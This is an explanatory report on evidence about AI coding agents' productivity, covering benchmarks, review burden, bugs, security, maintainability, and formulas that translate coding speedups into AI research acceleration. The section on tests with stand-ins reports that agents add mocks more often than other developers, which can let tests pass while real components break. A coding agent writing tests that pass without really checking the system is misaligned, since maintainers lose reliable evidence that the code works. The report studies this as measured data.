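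Cognition, the company that sells Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept the code. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading criteria cover correctness, test quality, style, and whether the change stays within its intended scope. Models at first did far worse on it than on benchmarks that only run tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so stricter grading explains only part of that gap.

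Scores rose over the following months, and Cognition made the benchmark harder. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, has 43% more requirements that a solution must meet to score at all, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Many of the added requirements concern things the instructions leave out. For example, a request may describe a bug that also exists in neighboring code, and a careful programmer would fix both.

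An attempt that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others earn points for how many of the criteria they satisfy. A score of 49.1% therefore means that at least 49.1% of attempts met the essential requirements. If those attempts earned 80% of the available points on average, the share is about 61%. The score doesn't measure the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

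Scores like these limit how much time an agent can save when nobody helps it. Suppose each task takes a person four hours, half of the agent's attempts are good enough to merge, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the person has to start again whenever the agent fails, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours, a speedup of 1.6. Even if instructing and checking took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed 2.

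That ceiling assumes a failed attempt is worthless. If the person can repair it in an hour, the average time falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 hour, and the speedup is 4. A forecaster therefore needs to know the repair time at least as much as the score. METR suggests a study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including rounds of review. It also asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, two of the measurements needed for such a study.

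### What open-source maintainers have done

Open-source projects are more exposed to careless code than companies are because anyone can submit it, and volunteer maintainers lack a manager's authority over the people who do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 60.7% of reviewers described low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as at least a minor issue, including 25.9% who called them a major problem.

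In January 2026, the cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying people who reported security flaws in it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) describes a surge of poor AI-generated reports that took up much of the maintainers' attention and produced few useful findings. These reports create the same imbalance as AI-generated code, because AI can write a plausible report in minutes but an expert may need much longer to show that it is wrong.

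Ending the payments took away a reason to send any report, good or bad, and losing the good ones would hurt software that so many people rely on.

### AI reviewers

AI can also review code, and its reviews arrive quickly. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) covers 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI also reviewed. The median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same one. AI review of AI-written pull requests was growing but still uncommon.

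Quick feedback doesn't necessarily reduce the work left for people. GitHub added an AI reviewer to Copilot in February 2025. Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Human contributors submitted many more changes in the first month, then fewer than those in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept growing.

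Most of those bots were simple programs for chores such as updating a project's dependencies. Coding agents accounted for only 1.7% of pull requests, so the study shows how contributors respond to an AI reviewer but provides very little evidence about AI-written code. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected a busy few months.

The tool did seem to speed up some merges. For a change of average size, the chance of merging at any given moment was 15.7% higher with Copilot's review than without. This advantage shrank by about 2 percentage points with each doubling in size, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that big changes still need human judgment. But on their estimates, a change would have to be more than 100 times the average size before the advantage disappeared.

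There is much less evidence on what AI reviewers catch and miss. In one favorable example from Cognition, an agent checking the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0 found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted, and people confirmed it. Xu and colleagues expect AI reviewers to struggle with new kinds of problem, connections between distant parts of a program, and unwritten design goals. Models also tend to miss unstated requirements when they write code, so an AI reviewer could easily overlook what an AI author overlooked. Researchers have only begun to evaluate these tools, according to He and colleagues, and a company that relies on them today is mostly guessing at what they miss.

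The company they studied relied on them heavily:

| At the company studied by He and colleagues | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so these shares imply that the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Careful review grew about as fast as the company could find people to do it, and most of the extra code did not receive it. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

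Waiting times show the same thing. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took 66 hours or more, and this improved in early 2026. Among changes that got a written human comment, that threshold was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The average change moved faster because fewer changes went through this slower review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, although some kinds of damage take longer to appear.

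Coding agents don't always lead to less review. In public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 toward the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. Open-source maintainers may have become more careful after a period of experimenting, while the company was under pressure to hit a target for merged changes.

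The company's experience matters more for a forecast, because AI developers are also private companies with unlimited access to the tools and strong reasons to hurry. Review didn't cancel out the company's gain in merged changes. But part of that gain came from giving each change less scrutiny, so the gain overstates what the company could have produced at its old standard of review.

### Counting everyone's hours

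Measuring human hours per accepted change would settle the question, if the count included authors' time, reviewers' time and time spent on rejected changes. Rejected work can make a large difference. Suppose that without AI a change takes four hours to write and one to review, and that the project accepts 80% of changes. Each accepted change then takes 5/0.8 = 6.25 hours. With AI, writing takes two hours and review takes 1.2. If the project still accepts 80%, the total falls to 4 hours, which preserves 90% of the time saved on writing. If it accepts only 60%, the total is 5.33 hours, which preserves little more than a third.

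Code-hosting sites already record when a change opens and closes. They would also need to record how long reviewers actively spend on it, which is easy to log while someone has the code open but harder when they test it on their own machine. Companies would also have to hold the standard of review constant, because a team could otherwise reduce its review time by reading less. They could do this by picking AI-written changes at random for full human review, regardless of how those changes would normally be handled. The hours spent on those reviews would show how long the old standard now takes to meet, and the faults found would show what the company misses when it skips full review.

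## Do bugs and upkeep cancel the gain?

Code that passes review can still take up people's time later. It may have functional bugs, which make the software do the wrong thing, or security flaws that attackers can exploit. It may also work correctly but be hard to change. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these problems use up some of the time AI saves. It doesn't show that they use up all of it, but most of the studies ended too soon to rule that out.

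### Rates and totals

Researchers count bugs using users' reports, failed releases, and changes that developers later reverse. They find security flaws using experts, scanning programs, and lists of vulnerabilities reported after release. They judge maintainability by timing how long someone takes to change the code, or by using a program to score it for features that make it hard to follow.

Most of these counts go up when people write more code, even if the code is no worse. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and 5% of them fail. With AI, it releases 200 and 4% fail. The failure rate has dropped by a fifth, but the team now has eight failures a month instead of five. The rate is the right measure of whether AI writes worse code, but the people on call to fix failures still have more work.

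The net gain also depends on how much work each failure takes to fix. In an example from the previous section, AI cut the time to write and review a change from 5 hours to 3.2. If the failure rate also rises from 5% to 6%, and a failure takes ten hours to fix, the average change takes 5.5 hours without AI and 3.8 with it, including fixes. The speedup then only falls from 1.56 to 1.45, and the failure rate would have to reach 23% to cancel the gain. But if the average failure takes 180 hours of work, perhaps because many people have to deal with an outage, the rise from 5% to 6% cancels the gain.

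### Bugs and failed releases

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research program, surveys people who build software about how fast their teams deliver it and how often releases go wrong. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links AI adoption to higher throughput, a reversal from the year before, but also to more instability, meaning releases that fail or need unplanned fixes. RedMonk (2025) quotes the comparison behind this result. If two people have the same traits, environment and processes, DORA expects the one who uses AI more to report both greater effectiveness and more instability.

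This is a correlation between survey answers. A manager under deadline pressure might push people to use AI and also let them skip some testing, and the lost testing would then look like an effect of AI. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that it was "no surprise" to see throughput improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

DORA followed this in May 2026 with a report on the return companies get from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), lists the report's figures on instability: incidents per pull request rose 242%, monthly incidents rose nearly 60%, and, in the report's model, the share of changes that fail rose from 5% to 6%.

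The first two figures can't describe the same teams over the same period. If incidents per pull request rose 3.4-fold while incidents rose 1.6-fold, pull requests must have fallen by about half, yet the report associates AI with more work per team. The figures may come from different samples or use different averages. The 242% is the most striking figure but probably the least useful. The 60% fits better with the change in failure rate, since a failure rate of 6% instead of 5%, on a third more changes, produces 60% more failures.

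Neither Sarkar's comparison of organizations using Cursor's agent nor the study of a business-software company in the previous section found a clear rise in the share of changes that developers reversed. This doesn't contradict DORA, because developers often repair a faulty change by adding another one, which doesn't count as a reversal, and they won't reverse a change for a bug that nobody has noticed.

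Most controlled experiments on bugs, including those described here, predate coding agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, published in 2024, in which about 100 people solved algorithmic problems in Python. Those using Copilot finished 42.3% faster and had fewer bugs, but small algorithmic problems are unusually easy to check. In the three company experiments that Cui and colleagues analyzed, the only measure of quality was how often the changed software built successfully. Builds succeeded less often with Copilot at Accenture, but the combined data show no difference.

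Companies' own accounts are mixed. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the increase led Spotify to review its testing, monitoring and ability to undo bad releases. In September 2026, Spotify published a post on what it had "learned (and fixed)" about quality, which suggests that it had found problems. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports in *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* that it raised throughput 2.5-fold without lowering its standards. A company can't observe what its failure rate would have been without AI, and companies that had poor results with AI are less likely to write about them.

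### Tests with stand-ins

Automated tests catch many bugs before release, and agents now write a growing share of these tests. Automated tests often replace part of the system with a stand-in, called a mock. For example, a test of an online shop's checkout might use a pretend payment service that accepts every card. This makes the test fast and repeatable. But if the real payment service changes and the checkout stops working, the test will still pass.

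Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 open-source projects, including 48,563 by agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added new stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of the others. Agents also mostly used one type of stand-in, while other developers used a wider variety, including simplified working versions of the real component.

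However, agents also added or changed tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% for everyone else. These shares imply that about 8% of agents' commits added stand-ins, against 3% of other commits, and about 15% changed tests without adding any, against 10%. A project could therefore end up with more stand-ins and also more tests of the real system.

The study doesn't establish how many stand-ins are too many, because Hora and Robbes counted stand-ins, not the bugs that got past them. They identified stand-ins by words such as "mock" or "fake" in the code. Of the 100 examples they checked by hand, 94 were correct, but this method would miss a stand-in with an unusual name. The "other" commits also include any AI-written code that left no trace of an agent. In projects where agents were more active, the gap narrowed to 36% against 28%, so part of the overall difference probably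 reflects which projects use agents.

### Security flaws

The total number of flaws matters even more for security than for ordinary bugs, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a system has 100 components, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If AI halves the risk per component but the system grows to 300 components, that chance rises to 78%.

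*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research on the security of AI-assisted code. Evaluations of early Codex models and of Copilot showed that the tools could write vulnerable code. Experiments had mixed results on whether people wrote more or less secure code with an assistant than without one. Either result is plausible, since a person can use an assistant to learn how to do something safely or can accept whatever it suggests.

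Passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure, because those tests check what the software should do and not what it should prevent. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Schreiber and Tippe (2025), which found that AI-generated code often contained hidden security weaknesses even when it passed such tests.

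Programmers no longer use most of the tools in these experiments. He et al. warn that flaws in Copilot's completions are a poor guide even to the agents of 2025, which write far more code at once and are supervised differently. For the agents of late 2026, this research supports only the weak conclusion that working code can be insecure. Forecasters shouldn't apply flaw rates from the early experiments to these agents.

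A useful comparison would give current models and human developers the same tasks, then run hidden security tests on every solution that works. Counts of vulnerabilities reported in real projects are a poor substitute. AI also helps people look for flaws, including ones that humans wrote decades ago, so a rise in reports may not mean that code is getting worse.

### When someone else changes the code

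Borg and colleagues tested maintainability by having people change code that others had written with or without AI. They recruited volunteers between October 2024 and January 2025, and 151 finished, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Some used AI assistants, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and others worked by hand. In the second phase, 75 new participants extended that code without AI. Of these, 40 were randomly assigned code from someone who had used AI, and 35 were assigned code from someone who hadn't.

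The people who got AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, which is consistent with no effect. Test coverage was about 70% in both groups. A program that scores how easy code is to maintain from 1 to 10 also found no clear difference, with averages of 8.49 and 8.44.

Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. A second analysis estimated that AI reduced later change time by 12.6% when the code's original author was a habitual AI user, but the interval ran from a 46% decrease to a 33% increase. Even the likely direction of the effect depended on the researchers' prior assumptions.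 The probability that AI-assisted code was quicker to change was 76% under neutral assumptions and less than 40% under pessimistic ones.

This experiment can't rule out slowdowns that could matter a lot. In the first phase, AI users had a 30.7% shorter median time, but they had chosen to use AI, so this isn't a causal estimate. In the second phase, the upper end of the interval is 38 minutes on top of 173, a 22% slowdown. If AI saves 31% of the time it takes to write a feature but adds 22% to every later change of the same size, two later changes use up the saving.

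The time measurements are also rough. Nearly half of participants took breaks, so Borg and colleagues mostly used those participants' own estimates instead of their recorded times.

An average maintainability score can mislead. One participant told the AI to do as much as possible and added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500. About 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The result had the second-highest maintainability score of the first phase, partly because the score is an average weighted by file size, so adding a lot of tidy code raises it without improving the original files. Whoever takes over the project also has several times as much code to maintain.

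The experiment's results are reassuring about a single later change to a small application, made by someone who reads the code carefully. It didn't test what happens when AI-written code builds up over years, and it predates widespread use of agents that can write a whole feature alone.

### Projects that adopted Cursor or agents

Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University followed whole projects over time. In one, He and colleagues matched 806 open-source projects that had added Cursor configuration files between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. They compared how the two groups changed from month to month, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of fixed differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. The study appears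 to be the one that Murphy-Hill and colleagues cited as *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. It separated 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. The table shows the average change after adoption, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

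| Change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agent as first visible AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agent after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (−6% to +12%) | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines added per month | +29% (+4% to +58%) | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% (+18% to +44%) | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
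| Code complexity | +42% (+27% to +57%) | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

Static-analysis warnings come from a program that checks code, without running it, for likely bugs, security problems and bad structure. Some warnings are false alarms. Complexity here is a score for how hard the code's logic is to follow, added up over the whole codebase.

**How long the effects last.** Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the extra output was gone after two months, while warnings and complexity stayed high. Projects whose first AI tool was an agent kept more of their gain and were still adding roughly 50% to 110% more lines up to six months later. Their complexity also kept growing, from 21% above the expected level in the first month to 49% five months later. Projects that already had an AI editor got only a brief increase in commits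 when they added an agent, and their output was below the expected level by the sixth month.

DORA's 2026 report describes nearly the reverse of the Cursor pattern. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast episode, summarizes DORA's pattern as a dip in productivity for one to three months before output climbs. Volunteers trying out a new tool can quickly write a lot of code and then lose interest. A company has to train people and change its procedures first, and its employees can't drop the tool so easily. A three-month study could therefore be too optimistic about volunteers and too pessimistic about companies.

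He and colleagues attribute much of the increase in warnings to larger codebases. In a second model, which accounts for a project's size and its warnings in the previous month, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9% (interval 3% to 16%). The 9% is an immediate effect that can build up over several months, so it is compatible with the 42% in the table. Cursor users at the time apparently wrote code that was harder to follow than other people's but had no more warnings for its size.

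He and colleagues also estimated how much a project's complexity reduces the code added the following month. All else equal, added lines were proportional to complexity raised to the power −0.718. Doubling complexity therefore multiplies added lines by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a drop of 39%. (The paper gives a drop of 64.5%, but that is the increase from halving complexity.) The 42% rise in complexity would reduce added lines by about 22%, whereas using Cursor multiplied them by 2.8 in the same model. Complexity would have to reach about four times its original level to cancel that gain.

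Upkeep reduced the gain from Cursor too little to explain why the gain disappeared. He and colleagues think many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped. The increase in output lasted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings. This fits their explanation, but people also have more reason to edit the settings when they are busy.

Both studies have weaknesses that matter for a forecast. Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, so they are very different from an AI company. In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was elevated two months before the agent arrived, so the agent can't have caused all of it. Agarwal and colleagues also had only 73 comparison projects for this group. The tools in both studies date from 2024 and 2025.

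### Extra work for core contributors

Maintenance can also fall on people other than those who save time with AI. Xu and colleagues studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft from July 2020 to July 2022. Copilot came out as a limited preview in June 2021 and officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages such as Java and C#, and followed 1,699 individual contributors.

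After Copilot's release, projects in the supported languages received more code, and developers had to revise it 2.4% more after submitting it. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. The core contributors, the quarter who had committed most before the release, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests but made 19% fewer commits.

If that drop is real, it is a serious problem, because projects depend heavily on these people. But Xu and colleagues couldn't observe who used Copilot, and people who commit unusually often one year tend to commit less the next, with or without AI. For the same reason, the least active contributors tend to commit more. The comparison with other languages could correct for this if the model included a separate trend for core contributors in those languages, but the published equation doesn't. Some of both changes may therefore be a statistical artifact.

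Xu and colleagues use the revisions to measure technical debt, the future work that a shortcut creates. But developers make these revisions before the code is merged, so they are closer to review work. Technical debt usually means the problems that reviewers miss or accept. The preview version of Copilot also only completed code, so the study is evidence of how work can shift between people, but it doesn't measure how much agents shift it today.

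### Can agents do the upkeep?

AI could also make maintenance easier. If an agent can fix bugs, add tests and rewrite bad code in minutes, a messier codebase may not matter much. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic used AI to make 800 fixes that nobody had been willing to make by hand.

Spotify provides the clearest figures. Its *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that teams had merged more than 1,500 pull requests from a coding agent that updates old code, for example by moving data-processing programs to a new version of a library. Spotify says the agent saved 60% to 90% of the time these migrations would have taken by hand. Its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million merged automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no human involvement. But that number covers several years of automation, much of which may have been ordinary scripts.

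Migrations suit agents well because somebody can describe the change once, the agent can repeat it across many programs, and existing tests show whether each program still works. Untangling a bad design is harder to specify and to check. Borg and colleagues' first phase gives limited evidence of how AI users did at this in late 2024. 72% of AI users cleaned up the recipe application's one badly structured function, compared with 46% of the others. But only 18% of AI users completely removed any of the application's overly complex methods, compared with 32% of the others. More of them reduced the complexity without getting rid of it. These groups weren't randomly assigned either.

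Even agents that are imperfect at maintenance could offset the rise in complexity that He and colleagues measured. If upkeep grows in proportion to complexity, a 42% rise turns 100 hours of yearly upkeep into 142. An agent that saves 30% of the labor brings this back to about 100, and one that saves 60% brings it down to 57. In the 60% case, the added complexity still takes 17 extra hours, since the same agent could have maintained the simpler code in 40, but the team spends less time on upkeep than it did before AI.

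This assumes that agents cope with messy code as well as they do with clean code. Viktor Farcic, a host of DevOps Paradox, argues that they don't, because an agent asked for a new feature reads the existing code and produces more of the same. If a project's tests fail at random, for instance, the agent will write more tests that fail at random. If he is right, debt would slow down agents as well as people. But he and his colleagues also suggest that complexity scores designed for human readers may penalize code that machines can check easily. Timing agents on the same change in clean and messy versions of a program would help settle this and cost much less than timing people.

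### Code that lasts a week

Poor maintainability matters less for short-lived code. Suppose AI saves three hours on writing a program but adds six minutes a week to its upkeep. The extra upkeep cancels the saving after 30 weeks. A company that keeps the program for five years spends 26 extra hours on upkeep, far more than it saved, while a researcher who deletes it after a week still saves 2.9 hours.

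Security flaws also matter little in a script that runs once on an isolated machine. But functional bugs can be worse in research than in a product. Customers complain within minutes if a shop's checkout breaks, while a bug in the program that scores an experiment may produce a wrong number that looks plausible. A team could then spend weeks and a lot of computing power on a technique that doesn't work, or abandon one that does. Counts of failed releases don't include this kind of error.

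Code from a successful experiment also tends to end up in the training systems that AI companies keep for years. A company can limit the damage by rewriting the code at that point, when it knows which small part is worth keeping, instead of holding every experiment to product standards.

### What a long-run study would track

A decisive study would have several companies start new components of similar size and randomly choose which ones their teams could build and maintain with agents. It would follow the code for at least two years and compare the total human hours spent on each feature still in use. Randomizing by component is easier than randomizing by person because the same people stay responsible for the code, whatever state it ends up in.

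For every failure, the companies would record which change caused it, how long it went unnoticed, how much harm it did and how many hours people spent on the repair. Repairs would include reversals and other fixes. Security experts would audit random samples of equal size from both groups without knowing which was which, so that neither group looked worse just because they had searched it harder. They would estimate the number of flaws per feature and in the whole component.

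Every six months, outside developers would make the same set of changes to each component, as in the second phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment. Half the developers should use AI, since most people will maintain code that way. If messy code slows down only those working by hand, the reply that upkeep will take little effort is mostly right. The original team should also be tested on predicting how parts of its own code behave, because a team that no longer understands its system may have no trouble until a problem comes up that an agent can't fix.

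Such a study would need about 8,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 6% one, and more if failures cluster within teams. A big company makes that many changes quickly, but timing the outside developers is more expensive. Borg and colleagues needed 128 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many, or roughly 500.

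The tools would also change several times before the study ended. Teams should be able to upgrade as usual, provided they record which version they used for each change, and new components should enter the study every few months. The researchers could then separate the effects of the code's age from those of the tool generation used to write it, and publish early results for each generation while people are still using it.

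## Does faster coding make AI research faster?

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to choose experiments, wait for the computing power to run them and make sense of the results. Nobody has directly measured how much extra research a coding speedup produces, so forecasters estimate it with formulas. Their estimates range from almost no acceleration to a near doubling of the pace, mainly because they put different numbers into the formulas.

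### The research multiplier in *AI 2027*

The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier". Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define it as how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI equal one week with it. It leaves out growth in the computing power used for training.

To forecast a date, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then divide by the multiplier, which rises as AI improves. For example, they think people would probably need about four years to get from a "superhuman coder" to a "superhuman AI researcher". With a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25, the four years become about four months.

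The 5 is their estimate of how much fully automated coding would speed up research. A superhuman coder does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. They treat this as a coding speedup of about 100 times. Research speeds up much less because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

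They reach 5 by multiplying several guesses. With code available almost instantly, a company could get more out of its scarce computing power in four ways. It could put all of it behind its best project for a while (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), lose less computing power to bugs (1.2 to 2 times), and learn more from each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times). Copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. The product is about 5.8, which they round down.

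This method may overestimate the multiplier. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used it for a superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, which they found implausible. They replaced it with 25, based mostly on small surveys. They acknowledge that the same problem could affect their estimate of 5 for coding, which they call "just a guess".

Today's coding agents also fall short of the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. According to *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, each *AI 2027* milestone can be read as referring to the AI's weakest relevant skill. On that reading, a superhuman coder has to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including whichever task would otherwise hold up the rest. An agent that is extremely fast at most tasks but needs help with a few doesn't qualify, and the forecast needs a rule for estimating how much such an agent speeds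 up research.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project concluded that its earlier rule had greatly overstated how much these partial coders contribute. A bug accounted for part of the error. The old model also ignored that new ideas tend to get harder to find, and it treated labor as the only input to software progress. Fixing the first two problems and choosing a more cautious rule made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. Adding computing power for experiments as an input delayed it by about another year.

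The new model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding gets experiments running sooner, and better taste makes each one more valuable. As coding improves, each further improvement matters less because the company runs short of computing power. But the correction may have gone too far. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings in November.

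### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In July 2026, Kwa took a more direct route, starting from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. He used a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output from the amounts of each input. The simplest version, known as Cobb-Douglas, is:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the amount of research a person produces, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, such as planning and analysis, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and doesn't help with anything else, the researcher uplift U is:

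U = M^β

If a researcher spends half their time coding and produces eight times as much code with AI, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. A researcher without AI would have to do everything 2.8 times faster to match them.

Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

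He presents the argument as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, for instance, thinks he changed his mind too much because of a single metric.

### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly matters, and when it does

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between code and other work. Kwa also tried a more general formula, which allows any elasticity σ:

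U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is the speedup per hour of coding. It can differ from M, the increase in total code, because people may change how much time they spend coding. If they divide their time to get the most research done, then M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). At σ = 1, people spend the same share of their time coding as before, so g and M are equal.

Kwa held M at 8 and worked out what each elasticity would imply:

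| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, people who can code faster spend the time they save on other things. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become about 23 times faster. Each extra line is worth little, but they gain a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same eightfold increase. These effects nearly cancel, so the overall gain is about the same in both cases.

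They cancel only because M happens to be about 8. For elasticities near 1, the change in the natural logarithm of U is approximately:

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. For much larger M, the elasticity matters a great deal. If a forecaster uses the 45-fold rise in code volume reported for the third quarter of 2026 as M, the uplift is 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1, and 12.2 at 2.

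The eightfold figure also puts a lower limit on the elasticity. If code couldn't replace other work at all, people with a fixed working day could at most double everything they did, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is unlikely because it would require a coding speedup of more than 23 times. But this assumes people use their time well, and someone who is sure that code can't replace judgment could conclude instead that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code.

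If AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy as human-written code, the uplift falls to 2.1. Rush's discounts for wordiness and low-value code leave 8/(1.5 × 2), or about 2.7, times as much useful code, and an uplift of 1.6.

Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than important code. The uplift is then between 2.3 and 2.7, or between 1.8 and 2.1 after correcting for wordiness. Some of the new code presumably goes into products such as Claude Code, which can earn Anthropic money without speeding up its research.

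If AI also makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times faster, the estimated uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March 2026. Kwa discounts that figure because it is self-reported, but still takes it as a sign that AI helps with more than code. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a rough formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

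A = U^0.55 × K^0.45

A is the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up, U is again researcher uplift, and K is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases. Holding K at 1 isolates the effect of AI help. An uplift of 2.8 then makes algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Greenblatt estimates that better algorithms account for about two-thirds of overall AI progress and larger training runs for the other third. If algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of A, overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of (2/3) × A + 1/3, as long as training compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

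We can apply the same steps to METR's late-2025 trial, where returning developers had an 18% time saving, a speedup of 1.22. The trial measured g instead of M, but the two are equal when the elasticity is 1.

| Starting figure | Coding factor | Researcher uplift | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Speedup of overall capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
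| The same, with code 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| The same, with Rush's discounts | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 18% less time per task | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The same formulas can therefore give a speedup in algorithmic progress of almost 80% or about 6%. Converting the trial's confidence interval in the same way gives a range from a 2% slowdown to a 14% speedup. The choice of elasticity can't explain the gap between the first and last rows, because it barely changes the result at a speedup of 1.22.

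The trial probably understates the gain and the code count probably overstates it, so neither row is a good estimate for late 2026. Still, a forecaster who starts from the trial would expect AI to have almost no effect on AI progress, while one who starts from the code count would think a large acceleration had already begun.

The exponent for labor is also uncertain. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an uplift of 2.8, the ends of that range give algorithmic speedups of 1.4 and 2.1.

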